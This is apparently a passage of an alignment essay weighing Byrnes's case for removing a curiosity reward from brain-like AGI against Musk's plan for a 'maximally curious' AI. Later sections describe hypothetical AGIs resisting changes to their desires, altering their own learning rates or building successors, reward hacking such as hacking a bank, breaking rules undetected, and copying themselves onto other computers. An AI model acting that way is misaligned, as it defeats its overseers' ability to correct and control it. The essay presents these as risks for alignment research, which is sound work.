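Byrnes pointed out that MiguelDev's question about a burning house was about capability, meaning whether an AI that is trying to save him from the fire will succeed. Alignment concerns whether the AI is trying to save him in the first place. Byrnes doesn't want an AI that cares about his welfare but is also "really curious how people behave when they're on fire", and so feels torn about whether to rescue him.

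How often this conflict would matter depends on how strong the drive is, which Byrnes doesn't estimate. In the solar-cell example, a small bonus led the agent to give up one unit of payoff. To take another invented example, suppose saving a person from a fire is worth 1,000 units to an AI, and watching the fire earns a curiosity bonus of 2. The AI saves the person. But if it values that person's privacy at only 1, it will read their diary for the same bonus. So a weak drive would do most of its harm in matters the AI had little other reason to care about. For an AGI without human social instincts, that could include almost everything people value.

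Byrnes repeated his view in 2025, writing in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that a curiosity drive "makes misalignment worse, not better". He was discussing rewards that depend on what an agent is thinking, and not only on what it does or what happens in the world. Byrnes believes that an AGI trained by RL will need some such rewards, and he takes compassion as the model. He would refuse to vaporize a planet of happy aliens to get his spouse a bubble tea, even if nobody could find out, because the thought of the aliens suffering feels bad. Curiosity also depends on what happens inside the agent, but it gives the agent no reason to be kind to anyone.

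This supports removing the drive, as does Byrnes's view that a capable AGI could plausibly do without it. But he hasn't explained how to remove it, and he doesn't predict that developers would bother.

### The case for a curious AI

Elon Musk has argued for nearly the opposite. When he introduced his company xAI in July 2023, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander quotes Musk's reasoning that an AI trying to understand the universe would favor humanity because a world with people is much more interesting than one without them. Musk also wanted to avoid programming a morality into the AI because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

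Musk still held this view in October 2026, when the biographer Walter Isaacson interviewed him for the podcast *The Builders*. In 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of the interview, Musk doubts that people can keep control of a superintelligence. He hopes that deep-seated curiosity would lead it to regard human civilization as a valuable product of evolution. People would then be like chimpanzees in a nature reserve, whom humans watch from a distance and don't try to rule. In a December interview with the magazine Tablet, translated in the same source, Musk suggested another goal for AI, maximizing the overall freedom of action of all humanity, which, unlike curiosity, at least refers to people.

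Musk's argument is a real challenge to Byrnes. Suppose an AGI wanted only to invent solar cells and to satisfy its curiosity. Curiosity might be its only reason to take an interest in people, and turning the drive off would remove whatever protection that interest gave them.

Alexander doubts that it would give them much. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he notes, and the flies usually fare badly. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human flourishing, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might also lose interest. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen, and once they knew, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. Byrnes cites this passage in support of his own view. It fits how a curiosity bonus works, because the AI would get less reward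 for having happy people around as it got better at predicting them.

In a footnote to *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares adds that keeping humans is not the most efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive. He and Yudkowsky make the fuller argument in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to their book, which mentions xAI's plan. They use symmetry as a neutral example. An AI that loved symmetry would not need to spare people for their matching left and right sides, because it could rearrange their atoms into something more symmetrical. Even if it had to keep people, it could clone the most symmetrical one and store the copies using few resources, much as factory farms keep hens for eggs. People who press farms to treat hens better do so because they care about hens, not because they want eggs.

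Yudkowsky and Soares say Schmidhuber, whose 1991 papers introduced the curiosity bonus, made the same mistake. He believed that an AI that preferred to make things simple would love humans because humans are so good at simplifying.

The efficiency argument assumes that an AI can replace people with something that serves its purposes better. An AI that couldn't yet do this might have reason to keep people for a long time. But Musk's argument works only if a curious AI would indefinitely find living, free and healthy people more rewarding than any alternative. Nothing in the curiosity bonuses researchers have built makes that likely. These replies concern an AI that cares about little except curiosity, whereas Byrnes expects his AGI to have several drives. They are good evidence that curiosity wouldn't protect people, but they don't show how much harm a small amount of curiosity would do.

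Alexander also doubts that anyone could reliably make an AI curious in the intended way, because different motives can produce the same behavior in training. An AI might explore the jungles of Guatemala and the moons of Neptune because it wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, since an empty one is easy to know completely. Or an AI might prefer random noise to people because noise is more complex, which would be the noisy-TV problem on a much larger scale.

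In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that xAI has already run into this difficulty. In 2025 its chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after being told not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Grok is a language model and the instruction wasn't a reward for curiosity, so the episode is only loosely relevant to a brain-like AGI. Programmers could read the curiosity term in such an AGI's source code, but it would be much harder for them to tell what the AGI had come to want as a result.

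Not all curiosity has to compete with what people value. MiguelDev thought curiosity could be good or bad depending on the situation, and that studying it might help with alignment. Another commenter, "the gears to ascension", distinguished curiosity as one of an AI's values from curiosity about what its true values are, and from an uncertain planner's search for information. Turning off the curiosity reward would target only the first of these. An AI that wanted to help people but wasn't sure what that meant would still have a reason to find out before doing anything drastic.

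Byrnes's later work suggests a difficulty, though he doesn't discuss this comment there. When people judge whether a strange new situation counts as "human flourishing", they consider it from different angles and check how they feel about it, which relies on their social instincts. An AGI without those instincts would have nothing equivalent to check, so more reflection might not bring it closer to a human answer. It could ask people instead, but it would have to care about their answer for the right reasons.

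### Separating the drive from the learning

If curiosity were part of how the learning system worked, programmers might be unable to remove it without damaging that system. One of Byrnes's readers raised this possibility, asking whether curiosity might come from the organization of the telencephalon, which includes the cortex and most of the brain's other learning areas, rather than from the Steering Subsystem. Curiosity might, for example, be mainly a motivation to reduce prediction error.

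Byrnes answered that learning from errors is different from being motivated to reduce them. A system learns from errors by adjusting its internal connections after a wrong prediction, while a motivation to reduce errors affects its decisions and rewards. He considers it uncontroversial that the cortex learns from its errors, but he isn't sure whether people are motivated to reduce them. Someone who only wanted to avoid prediction errors could spend all day in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens, but people seldom want to do that and often seek out novelty. They do sometimes dislike being confused, though, and Byrnes thinks they may have a general motivation to reduce errors that other motivations can outweigh.

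This distinction is a reason for optimism about removing the drive, at least if a programmer has written the curiosity bonus as a separate term. In that case, it doesn't matter where the corresponding circuit sits in a human brain.

The curiosity drive would be harder to remove if the AGI's designers had copied a brain circuit without fully understanding it, because the same signal might both reward curiosity and do another job, such as guiding where the learning system concentrates. The Steering Subsystem might use such signals to help set up the Learning Subsystem's architecture, but Byrnes leaves its role in that setup vague. Nobody can know whether removing curiosity would disrupt other functions until someone builds such a system.

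### A liking that outlasts its reward

Even a clean removal would act on the reward and not directly on what the AGI had already learned to want. In Byrnes's account, the algorithm that updates desires resembles temporal difference learning, a standard RL method. In a much simplified form, it adjusts the value that an agent puts on an activity each time the agent tries it:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

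The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment. In an invented example, curiosity has given an AGI a value of 2 for investigating surprises, and programmers then cut the reward to zero. With α at 0.1, each investigation removes a tenth of the remaining value, so the value falls to about 0.7 after 10 investigations and about 0.01 after 50. This decay applies only to the part of the liking that came from the curiosity reward, not the part that came from usefulness.

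The decline depends on two conditions. First, the desire-updating algorithm has to keep running. Byrnes discusses turning it off for a different purpose, to stop an AGI from exploiting mistakes in its reward function, which it will do if its desires match that function too closely. An AGI rewarded for positive human feedback, for example, might kidnap people's families to force them to give it. If programmers stopped all updates soon after removing the curiosity reward, α would be zero and the liking for surprises would stay at 2. Byrnes thinks stopping all updates at a set time is too crude, and prefers to limit certain updates in certain situations. Anyone who combined such limits with removing curiosity would have to let the liking for surprises keep changing.

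Second, the AGI must have the experiences that would change its mind. Byrnes says he wants to visit Paris but never has. The desire exists in his brain but hasn't affected his actions. An AGI might want to see how people behave in a fire without ever having had the chance. Ordinary training might not weaken that desire, and a test of its past behavior wouldn't reveal it.

Some reactions can also sustain themselves. In Byrnes's account, the brain learns to predict a visceral reaction, and the prediction then triggers the reaction. If the idea of spiders makes someone tense, the tension seems to confirm that the reaction is justified. Thousands of encounters with harmless garden spiders may not help, and the person may need carefully designed exposure therapy. Byrnes thinks this applies to many innate reactions but doesn't list curiosity among them. If it did apply, an AGI might still find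 surprises exciting long after its programmers had set the bonus to zero.

Evidence from Montezuma's Revenge suggests the opposite, since agents didn't keep repeating actions whose novelty had worn off. But those agents were still getting a bonus for novelty elsewhere, and they had nothing like Byrnes's visceral reactions. It seems reasonable to expect a liking for discovery to weaken once the drive is removed, but unsafe to assume it would disappear.

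### Resistance and timing

Byrnes assumes by default that AGIs will want to keep their desires as they are, so an AGI that understood its own training might resist losing its curiosity drive. He compares AGIs to someone who is desperate to prevent nuclear war and is partway through a long disarmament project. That person would refuse a drug that made them content with the world as it is, because the project would then fail. An AGI could protect its desires indirectly by avoiding experiences that might change them, just as Byrnes avoids cigarettes so he won't get addicted. It could also hack into itself and alter its learning rates, or build a successor with different code.

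Yudkowsky and Soares make much the same argument in *If Anyone Builds It*, using an imagined pill that would make someone care only about making tiny titanium cubes. The person would be glad of the change afterward, but that is no reason to take the pill now. By the same logic, an AGI that valued discovery for its own sake would expect to make fewer discoveries without its curiosity drive, so it would have a reason to stop anyone from removing it.

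This is compatible with their suggestion that an AI might replace its own curiosity drive, because the two predictions apply to AGIs with different desires. An AGI that mainly wanted good solar cells would see curiosity as a distraction and might welcome its removal. Byrnes thinks the pressure to preserve desires is very strong but not inevitable, since people are often happy for their desires to change as they get older. He thinks it applies most clearly to desires about the distant future, so an AGI that mildly enjoyed surprises might not put up much resistance to losing that enjoyment.

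However, cooperation wouldn't necessarily be good news, because an AGI that gave up curiosity because it interfered with making solar cells would then pursue solar cells more single-mindedly.

Timing the removal is difficult because an AGI that knows enough to do without the drive may also be able to anticipate the change and interfere. Byrnes describes a similar threshold for bad reward functions. An AGI with a drive to increase a bank balance would work well for a while, then fail catastrophically once it was competent enough to think of hacking into the bank's website. So an AGI may not be able to do without curiosity until about the time it becomes dangerous, or even later.

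Lowering the bonus earlier could leave the AGI less capable, so developers would want a period in which it was capable enough to do without the drive but still too weak to do serious harm. Nobody has shown that such a period would exist. Performance tests could help developers judge whether the AGI still needed the drive, but they would be less useful for judging whether it could do serious harm. An AGI can still get full reward if it breaks rules without being caught, and Byrnes expects one trained on visible behavior to learn to do this. It might begin with small, deniable violations and later copy itself onto other computers and gather resources.

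### The rest of the reward function

Even if removal worked perfectly, the AGI would still have its other drives. An AGI that wants a larger bank balance would be just as willing to hack the bank if its curiosity were removed. Byrnes believes nobody currently knows how to write any innate drive that would definitely keep such an AGI under control, including drives that sound harmless. He says no one knows how to implement one obvious candidate, a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants.

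A reader asked Byrnes whether today's language models, which are helpful and docile in most situations, show that developers do know how. He replied that these models are irrelevant to his argument because a brain-like AGI would be too different from them. On that view, he can't take much reassurance from success with language models, even if it continues.

Byrnes thinks the most promising replacement drives would probably resemble human compassion. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* discusses three ways that approach could fail. The AGI might care about the wrong set of beings. Human honesty and helpfulness might depend on a balance of power, which wouldn't exist between people and a superintelligence. Or the AGI's desires about future outcomes might gradually overwhelm its desire to act well. Removing curiosity wouldn't solve that last problem, because the AGI would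 still need desires about the future to set out to invent a solar cell.
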